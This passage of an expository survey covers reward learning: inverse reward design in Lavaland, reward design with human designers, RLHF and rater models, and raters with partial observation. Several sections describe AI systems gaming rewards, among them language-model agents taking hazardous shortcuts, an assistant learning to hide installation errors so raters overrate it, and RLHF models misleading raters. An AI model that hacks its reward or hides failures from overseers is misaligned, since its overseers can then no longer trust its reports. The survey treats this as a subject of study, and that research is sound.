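where the sum runs over all paths ξ. This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map under Alice's reward, then pretends that she demonstrated this behaviour β times. In the example, the posteriors become 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50, close to the exact answer.

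The second approximation also shows that, under this model, a written reward provides only about as much information as a demonstration on the training map, so it leaves the same kinds of ambiguity. The advantage is that the robot can allow for this ambiguity when it plans.

### Lava and gold

No route on the training map crosses lava, so the weight of lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. Its posterior therefore equals its prior, whatever Alice wrote. Suppose weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, and the robot now faces a map where it can either cross one cell of lava or take a detour that lowers its reward by 2.

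| Weight of lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| +10 | 10 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | −2 |
| Worst case | −10 | −2 |

A planner that maximises expected reward crosses the lava. Its uncertainty about the weights makes no difference, because maximising the average of several reward functions is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a *risk-averse* planner, which chooses the path with the best worst case and so takes the detour. It would also avoid a pot of gold that Alice had never mentioned, since the same three weights would be equally likely for gold.

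A better prior would help with both. If the robot gave the three lava weights probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average would be −3, and even the first planner would take the detour. This prior cannot come from Alice's reward, so it has to come from other knowledge, such as that she values the robot and that lava would destroy it. De Font-Reaulx describes this kind of inference.

Worst-case planning also depends on the reference point the modeller chooses. Suppose the robot counts lava cells relative to the shortcut, so the shortcut's count is 0 and the detour's is −1. The shortcut is worth 0 under every weight, while the detour is worth 8 if the weight is −10 and −12 if it is +10. The detour has the lower worst case, so the same planner crosses the lava, even though the differences between the routes are unchanged. Of three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried,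 the average behaviour on the training map worked best. That map contains no lava, so a route that avoids lava has a relative count of 0.

They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole path. The robot works with a limited sample of possible weights, and taking the worst case over a whole path relies on one member of that sample being pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

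### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured the share of runs in which each touched lava.

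In the simplest version, the robot could recognise all the terrain types, but the proxy's weight for lava was arbitrary. A second version tested reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed during training, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava, while one using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that touched lava.

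In the harder versions, the robot could not recognise terrain directly. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, the results were much like those of the simple versions.

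Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell a target. The inference was also harder, because the labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The robot had to both find a reward that reproduced the right behaviour and work out which parts of that reward were uncertain.

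These experiments show that the method makes a robot cautious, but they don't measure what the robot loses by being cautious. A robot that never moved would have avoided the lava perfectly, and the test maps contained no unexpected gold. The researchers also chose the planner's settings by comparing them on the two simple versions, so the results on those versions may be somewhat inflated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. The method assumes that a linear reward can represent what the designer wants, but if the robot recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three could do so. The method also has to solve each planning problem explicitly, which is slow in complex environments, and it treats designers' errors as independent and random. No human designers took part in the study.

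The robot must also know which environments the designer had in mind. If Alice had thought about lava and decided that her robot could safely cross it, a robot that knew only her test maps would disregard that decision.

### Designing for one environment at a time

People did write the rewards in a follow-up study. A designer usually needs one reward function that works in many environments, and changing it to fix the behaviour in one often spoils another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them:

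P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Suppose a designer writes a separate reward for a robot in each of two kitchens, one with a vase and no people, the other with a person and no vase. She gives approaching the vase a weight of −4 in the first and approaching the person a weight of −6 in the second, and leaves the other weight at 0 in each. Averaging the two rewards would halve both penalties. Ratner and colleagues' method ignores the zeros, because they had no effect on what the robot did in those kitchens.

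In one study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a vase, a table and a person. Everyone tried designing for each environment separately and for all of them at once. On average, separate design took 51 per cent less time and produced rewards that led to 70 per cent less regret in new environments. In three follow-up studies with 80 people each, it reduced time by an average of 26 per cent and regret by 44 per cent. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When maps contained only two types or all five, the two methods did about equally well.

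Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the rewards people had written for all the maps at once. This reduced regret compared with following those rewards literally, though separate design still did better. The result directly supports treating a written reward as evidence. But the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants only had to find weights that would produce it. Someone designing a real robot also has to decide what it should do, and may forget to account for hazards such as lava.

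### Asking the designer

A robot could ask about unfamiliar things instead of avoiding them all. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 non-stop daytime flight she wanted. Because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight in training, she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later buys one.

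Ordinary inverse reward design would not solve this, because Alice's final reward shows which flight she considers best but little about how she ranks the others. With Mindermann and colleagues' program, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. If the flights are otherwise alike, choosing the second function shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth at least $2 to her.

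The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the program cannot predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even given her true reward. Asking about two almost identical flights would be pointless, because she would answer more or less at random.

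Asking a designer several small questions, each offering only a few reward functions, can eventually reveal more than asking her to choose once from a large set. If a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of four reward functions, she gives one of four possible answers, but if she compares the functions in pairs, her answers can reveal which of 24 possible rankings is hers. In simulations with 100 flights and with a small navigation task, random small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions by information gain did better still. The program could also learn a non-linear true reward by asking only about linear ones. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty fell but it performed badly.

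The simulated designers had exactly the β that the program assumed, and they found large questions no harder than small ones. Real designers would probably differ in both respects. The questions concern behaviour in the training environment, so the answers cannot reveal the weight of something absent from it, such as lava.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, deal with missing features by letting the robot propose new environments:

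1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments considered so far.
2. The robot updates its probabilities for the true reward.
3. It samples other environments and estimates how much the designer's reward for each would reduce its uncertainty.
4. It shows the designer the most informative one, and she revises her reward.

The experiments used a simulated car merging into the left lane. The most informative environments were often not the ones that looked hardest. In one, the road had only two other vehicles, but the current reward caused a crash. With simulated designers, the method led to less regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the closest cars and traffic cones.

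He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. When the robot chose the environments by information gain, the experts' rewards led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions. Some of the proposed environments also exposed behaviour that broke none of the criteria but the experts disliked, such as narrowly missing another vehicle. The sample was small and the task was simplified, but the experts designed rewards for behaviour they preferred instead of copying a path.

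The robot can only propose environments that its simulator can produce. Someone still has to think of adding lava to the simulator, but they no longer have to foresee how the reward function will score it.

### When the evidence conflicts

A written reward may also conflict with other evidence about what someone wants. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Learning from her words may give high confidence that she prefers toast, while learning from her choices gives high confidence that she prefers cake.

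Multiplying the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule recommends for independent evidence, can produce nonsense when one of the human models is wrong. Suppose there are three equally likely hypotheses:

| Alice wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.58 |

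The most likely conclusion fits neither her words nor her choices. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the robot stay uncertain between toast and cake until it learns more.

They want the combined distribution to include compromises between the trade-offs that the two sources imply. Suppose Alice can choose from four flights: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest, which suggests weights of −1 for each dollar and −9 for each hour. Her past choices suggest −9 for each dollar and −1 for each hour. The first reward picks the $9 flight and the second picks the $1 flight, but weights of −5 and −5 would pick the $2 flight, and weights of −4 and −6 would pick the $6 flight. An assistant should treat any of the four flights as possibly the best for her and ask her before booking.

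However, when both sources recommend the same behaviour, such as using soap to wash the dishes, the robot should be able to act on it without asking. This makes the robot more useful but less safe, because it will not question a mistake that both sources share.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, searches for reward functions that produce behaviour that falls between what the two sources imply. Simpler methods search for weights between the two sets of weights, without accounting for how the weights affect behaviour in a particular environment. In a toy environment, the new method balanced caution and usefulness well, and a variant was more robust to errors in the sources.

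They also describe a less drastic precaution than worst-case planning. The robot starts on a plan but pauses before any action that would make one of the plausible goals much harder to achieve. For example, it could heat the oven while unsure whether Alice wants cake, but would check with her before using the last avocado in something else.

### Proxy rewards and capable agents

Reward hacking also occurs in agents built on language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2025 into text versions of small grid worlds. An agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the task's designers want. In one world, a shortcut leads through a hazardous area, and all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39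 on the hidden score.

Çağatan and Zhao's boat race example is less convincing. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect reward repeatedly, which they call reward hacking. But it earned an observed reward of only 9.43, compared with 24.07 for a model that completed laps, so the loop was a poor strategy even for collecting observed reward.

The prompts also left out the goal. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so not knowing the goal caused much of its failure. It still scored well below the best model, which reached 48.42 without that instruction. Reinforcement learning on smaller models raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it.

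Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens when an agent becomes very good at maximising a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do little harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world in ways that suit the objective and are disastrous for people. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V† between these two levels of performance and prove that staying above it requires the proxy r̂ to contain at least this much information about the true reward r*:

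I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ ε)

Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, and ε is slightly above the true reward that an agent would earn by pursuing an arbitrary objective. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe alternatives.

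If V† is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if p or ε is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues think it will be prohibitive in complex environments, and suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. But the bound depends on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

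The theorem also assumes that learning the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but learning one group's reward still reveals nothing about another's. This is a severe restriction, since someone who knows that Miriam hates flu can predict what she will think of many other things.

Marklund and colleagues' argument seems to apply to the planners in the lava example, although they do not discuss inverse reward design. Both planners maximise a fixed score for each path, either the average or the worst case across the possible weights. A robot that keeps asking questions is different, because its objective changes as it learns. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as one way to reduce the risk.

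The other way they suggest is to limit the agent's capabilities, for example by keeping its behaviour close to a safe starting policy. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information can still improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Their results cover any fixed objective that scores outcomes, including one learned from people's choices between alternatives.

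## What raters are assumed to judge when they compare options

Comparing two options is usually easier than writing a reward function. Someone who doesn't know how many points a summary deserves can often tell which of two summaries is better. Developers of language models therefore collect many of these comparisons and infer a reward function from them. This inference also needs a human model, here a model of the *rater*, the person who compares the options.

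### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual human model comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If options A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the rater prefers A with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))) = σ(β (r(A) − r(B)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is Boltzmann-rational choice with two options. Developers usually set β to 1, which only fixes the scale of the scores.

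Suppose raters prefer summary A to B 80 per cent of the time and B to C 73 per cent of the time. The gaps between the scores are then 1.39 and 1, so the gap between A and C is 2.39, and raters should prefer A to C 92 per cent of the time. This prediction doesn't require anyone to compare A with C, and a very different result would count against the model. Comparisons show only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions.

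Nobody can estimate a separate score for every possible summary, so developers train a neural network, the *reward model*, to score any text. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen ≻ rejected)

A rater's choice adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if the network gave it 0.2. A network that always gave 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.69.

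The reward model is one part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a system with three parts: people compare options, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to score well on it. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the approach in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots, with raters comparing short clips of behaviour. For a language model, the last stage maximises

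E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises the model for moving far from where it started, which limits how far it can exploit the reward model's errors. The policy that maximises this expression is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ)

If raters prefer summary A to summary B 80 per cent of the time and the original model wrote the two equally often, then when τ is 1 the trained model writes A in 80 per cent of the cases where it writes either. When τ is 0.25, it writes A in 99.6 per cent of them. *Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges this equation to express the reward in terms of π and π₀. Developers can then fit the language model to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, but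 they still assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

The formula is a simple theory of the rater's mind, in which raters place all options on one scale and know where each belongs, apart from random errors. This may be accurate enough when raters compare summaries they can read in full. When they compare clips of behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the developer also has to decide what a clip's score includes.

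### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Most methods assume that raters add up the rewards within each clip, or *segment*. This sum is the segment's *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead compare what the agent did with the best it could have done. The shortfall is the segment's *regret*, which is a quantity of reward here and not an emotion:

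regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the segment. V*(s) and Q*(s, a) are the values of a state and of an action under the best policy. When actions have predictable results, most of the terms cancel, leaving

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10. Two segments each last two steps and start four steps from the goal, where the value is 10 − 4 = 6.

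| Segment | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 8 | 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 4 | 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will choose each segment half the time. The regret model uses the difference in regret in the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 1, it predicts that 98 per cent will choose the segment that approaches the goal. Knox and colleagues also describe two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first clip ends before the impact, it has the higher partial return.

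The partial return and regret models also differ in how they count luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 100 with a probability of 0.01, so buying one loses 1 on average. If someone buys a ticket and wins, the segment's partial return is 98, compared with 0 for not buying. But its regret is 1 because buying was a poor decision, so the regret model predicts that 73 per cent of raters will prefer not buying. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider a third model, the *change in expected return*, which adds the partial return to the change in value between the segment's start and end. It agrees with the regret model about the two walks but ranks buying and winning above not buying. It suits raters who care where the agent ends up, whether by skill or luck.

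### What people preferred

Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test the first two models and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

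| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts each loss back into a probability (a geometric mean). The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable because some participants rated two paths equally good, and even a perfect prediction of that answer has a loss of 0.69. A more direct test supports the idea behind regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more.

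The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model when the researchers learned rewards from small sets of comparisons. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always did well. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced driving worse than random moves.

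Teaching participants the reward function let the researchers check the inferred rewards against the true ones. But participants were applying a scoring rule they had just learned, so the study is better evidence of how people use a reward function to compare paths than of how they express their own values. The researchers also excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep. This is reasonable in a game with known rewards, but in ordinary preference learning, deciding which preferences come from misunderstandings requires a normative assumption.

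The regret model requires raters to know the best action from every state, which a beginner judging chess moves does not. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a less demanding model in which raters only need to understand what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating. For example, a learner and a racing driver might enter a bend at the same speed, and a rater might expect only the learner to crash. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that raters mentally extend an unfinished segment, and that their preference can reverse if they imagine a worse continuation. Both proposals assume that the rater has a forward model of the agent, much like the onlooker's model of the student among the food trucks.

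### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments determine which policies are best. If raters judge by partial return, there are three situations in which the comparisons may not determine this:

- *Raters never make mistakes.* Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and refusing it gives 0. A perfectly reliable rater prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing, but would rank them the same way if the prize were 9, when the gamble is no longer worth taking. Random errors would show how large the gaps are, as they did for the woman walking to work.
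- *Tasks can end at different times.* Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged. But a walker who pays 1 per step wants to reach the goal, while one who earns 1 per step may prefer to wander forever.
- *Segments last one step.* The comparisons then cannot reveal how much the rater discounts later rewards, though this can change which policy is best.

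However, finding the best policies is not the same as finding the reward function. The man's morning walks could not show whether he wants the coffee or wants to be in the café, but his comparisons can if he judges by partial return. The step from the café to the office is worth 3 to him if he wants the coffee and −2 if he wants to be in the café, while walking directly from home to the office is worth 1 either way. If we ask him to compare these two steps, he will prefer the step from the café 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

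If he judges by regret, he will prefer the step from the café 73 per cent of the time in both cases. That step has a regret of 0, since it is the only thing he can do there, and walking directly from home has a regret of 1. The driver choosing where to drop him off would therefore still not know which he wants. Comparisons based on regret are informative about what to do in a familiar environment, but they can hide differences in reward that matter in a new one.

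### Mistaking advantage for reward

If regret describes raters better, it is surprising that methods based on partial return work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. An algorithm that assumes partial return looks for a number for each step such that the sums explain the raters' choices. If raters judge by regret, the numbers it finds are estimates of the *optimal advantage*:

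A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

A step's advantage is the negative of its regret. In the walking example, the advantage is 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, whereas the true reward for either is −1.

Treating the advantage as a reward does little harm if the estimate is exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the best policies stay the same. A machine can learn faster this way, because the immediate score reflects each action's long-term consequences.

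Errors in the estimate can cause trouble, and comparing segments of equal length won't reveal an error that adds the same amount to every step. If the estimate is 1.5 too high at every step, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. A machine that maximises the total can gain 1 each time it steps forward and back, so it will never finish. A machine that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will still walk to the goal. These two ways of using the estimate performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the best loop had a positive score and whether the task was one the machine should finish.

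They found that the problem shrinks if the training data include segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This pushes the score of the best action in each state towards 0, though not all the way. The advantage also depends on the environment in which raters judged it. If someone blocks the direct path, a step away from the goal may become the best move, but its learned score will still be −2.

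For language models, developers usually treat each answer as one step and ignore the rest of the conversation. This assumes that later turns don't matter under partial return, whereas under regret the score already includes them. For example, a rater might prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because she expects it to lead to a better answer later. Knox and colleagues show that the same code can implement both interpretations, so developers don't have to choose between them for single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions.

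### Raters who cannot see everything

So far, the rater has seen everything the agent did. In practice, raters can, like Sally, have a false belief about something that happened out of sight. In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as though the hand was holding it.

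Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add the rater's beliefs to the formula. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and considers what might have happened. She then compares the expected returns:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

G is the true total reward of what happened, and the expectation uses the rater's own probabilities. One example in the paper is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the rater thinks an empty log means a hidden error with probability 0.2 and a skipped installation with probability 0.8, and the returns are as follows.

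| What happened | Log | True return | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Empty | −6 | −1.2 |
| Assistant skipped the installation | Empty | 0 | −1.2 |

With β set to 1, the rater prefers the empty log to the error message 94 per cent of the time, although a hidden error is worse for her than a visible one. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it rewards the assistant for hiding errors. It would stop rewarding this only if she believed that more than two-thirds of empty logs hid an error.

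Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy makes raters overestimate its performance more than they would overestimate the best policy's, so it looks better. The definition is based on the effect on raters' beliefs and does not require the machine to intend anything.

A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some true reward to avoid being underestimated. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message and is worth 6, but is worth only 5 with a long report, because the user dislikes reading it. If the rater thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or a skipped installation worth 0, she values silence at 3, so the assistant learns to write long reports. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving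 no time to plan the next.

They prove that when each course of events produces a definite observation, a policy that looks best but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that a truly best policy does not look best. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, because it learns from the same comparisons.

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could only partly correct for them. If raters saw everything and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of whole sequences would determine every return up to a constant. When some events are hidden, some differences in return cancel out in the rater's expectation, so no comparison can reveal them. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values what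 she sees at 5, the true returns could be 6 without the arrangement and 4 with it, or 0 without it and 10 with it. A machine that inferred the second pair would learn to hide errors even with a correct model of her beliefs.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The simulated raters followed the Boltzmann formula, an assumption the researchers consider optimistic. There is also some evidence of the problem with real people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF could train language models to mislead human raters with limited time or skill into overrating the models'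 answers and programs.

### Modelling what the rater thought she saw

Nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing the rater's beliefs as a short list of features instead. If w(i) is how much the rater likes feature i, the return of what happened, ξ, and her evaluation of what she saw, o, are

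G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) w(i) and G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) w(i)

λᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, and εᵢ is how strongly the rater believes it is present. The developer uses her evaluations and beliefs to find w, then uses w to evaluate what really happened. Suppose a robot hand is only in front of a ball, but she praises it because she thinks it grasped the ball. The machine should learn that she likes grasping, not that she likes a hand in front of a ball.

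In one of their examples, a rater evaluates pieces of code and misses a security flaw. Suppose working code is worth 3 to her and a flaw is worth −8. She gives the flawed code a 3. A learner that assumes she saw the flaw will infer that flaws are worth 0 to her. If the learner's model of her includes the fact that she missed it, the learner will infer nothing about flaws. This is safer as long as the learner takes the uncertainty into account, because a reward function that favours flaws would fit her feedback equally well.

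Suppose she also rates another piece of code, notices its flaw, and gives it −5. The learner that models her beliefs can infer the flaw's correct value, −5 − 3 = −8, even though she still misjudges the first piece. For the other learner, two apparently identical programs have ratings of 3 and −5. If it averages them, it gets −1 and estimates the flaw's value at only −4. More feedback therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the learner can identify which mistakes the rater made.

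Lang and Forré call a model of the rater *complete* when her evaluations determine the return of everything that can happen. This holds if her beliefs about the examples can be added and subtracted in suitable proportions to match the true features of any possible behaviour. Prior knowledge can also fill gaps in the evaluations. If children who like scary stories always dislike moral lessons to the same degree, an observer can learn how a child feels about scary stories from her reaction to moral lessons, without showing her a scary story.

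The theory assumes that the developer knows the rater's features and beliefs, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré therefore let the developer use a richer model than the rater's own, provided that it is complete and can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that hers can. They propose building one from a large pretrained model, whose internal features might translate linearly into human concepts, but they report no experiments. A richer model can leave more ambiguity than the rater's own, because it allows for distinctions she doesn't make.

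### Gains, losses and other kinds of feedback

Prospect theory has inspired a different model of raters. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight, and become less sensitive to changes farther from that point. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used it in 2024 to design a training method called KTO, after Kahneman and Tversky. KTO does not need comparisons, only labels that mark each answer as good or bad. It computes

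r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

which measures how much likelier training has made the answer. The reference point z is an estimate of the average of r over the model's own answers. The method then maximises

- a σ(κ(r − z)) for a good answer;
- b σ(κ(z − r)) for a bad answer.

The weights a and b set how much good and bad answers count, and κ sets how quickly the curve flattens. If a and κ are 1 and z is 0, raising r for a good answer from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. Answers near the reference point therefore affect training most. Answers labeled good have little effect if the model gives them very low probability, which helps if the labels are mistakes but not if they reflect an unusual preference.

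Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or outperformed methods that use comparisons, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is evidence that the loss function is useful, but not that raters experience answers as prospect theory describes. The "gain" in the formula is a change in the model's probabilities, which raters never see. Prospect theory's best-known evidence also comes from choices between gambles for money, not from judgments of answers. In addition, KTO does not give losses extra weight when a and b are equal.

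Comparisons, demonstrations and written rewards also have a common form, which Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan described in 2020 as *reward-rational choice*. A person chooses c from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour ψ(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[r(ψ(c))])

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either segment | The chosen segment |
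| Demonstration | Any possible path | The path taken |
| Written reward | Any proxy the designer could write | What the robot would do with it in training |
| Physical correction | Any push on the robot's arm | The path after the push |
| Order to stop | Stopping the robot or letting it continue | The path up to that point, or the whole path |

The rater's beliefs enter the model through the function ψ. In the installation example, an empty log stands for whatever the rater thinks produced it. The common form lets a machine combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, but the assumptions may still be false. People may take more care when writing a reward than when comparing their fiftieth pair of answers, so β may differ between tasks. Combining two kinds of feedback can also produce nonsense if the model of one is badly wrong, as it did for Alice's words and choices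 about toast and cake.

Current research mostly uses the simpler models. *SP3O* says that most work on learning from preferences still assumes partial return, while *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists partial return and regret as the two mainstream options. For language models, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* says that Bradley–Terry is the common choice and that many recent studies replace human raters with automatic ones. Bradley–Terry then describes another model's choices, and how closely those reflect what people want depends on how well that model predicts human judgements. These papers describe published research, and companies may train their newest models differently.

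### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers could change how raters answer instead of improving the human model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in three ways with the delivery game. They showed people each path's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage answers based on partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage answers based on regret. They then checked whether the answers fitted the intended model better than a control group's did, and whether the rewards learned from them were better.

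| What the researchers changed | Intended model | People (changed / control) | Better fit? | Better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
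| Trained people in a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not reliably | Yes |
| Changed the question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not reliably | Yes |
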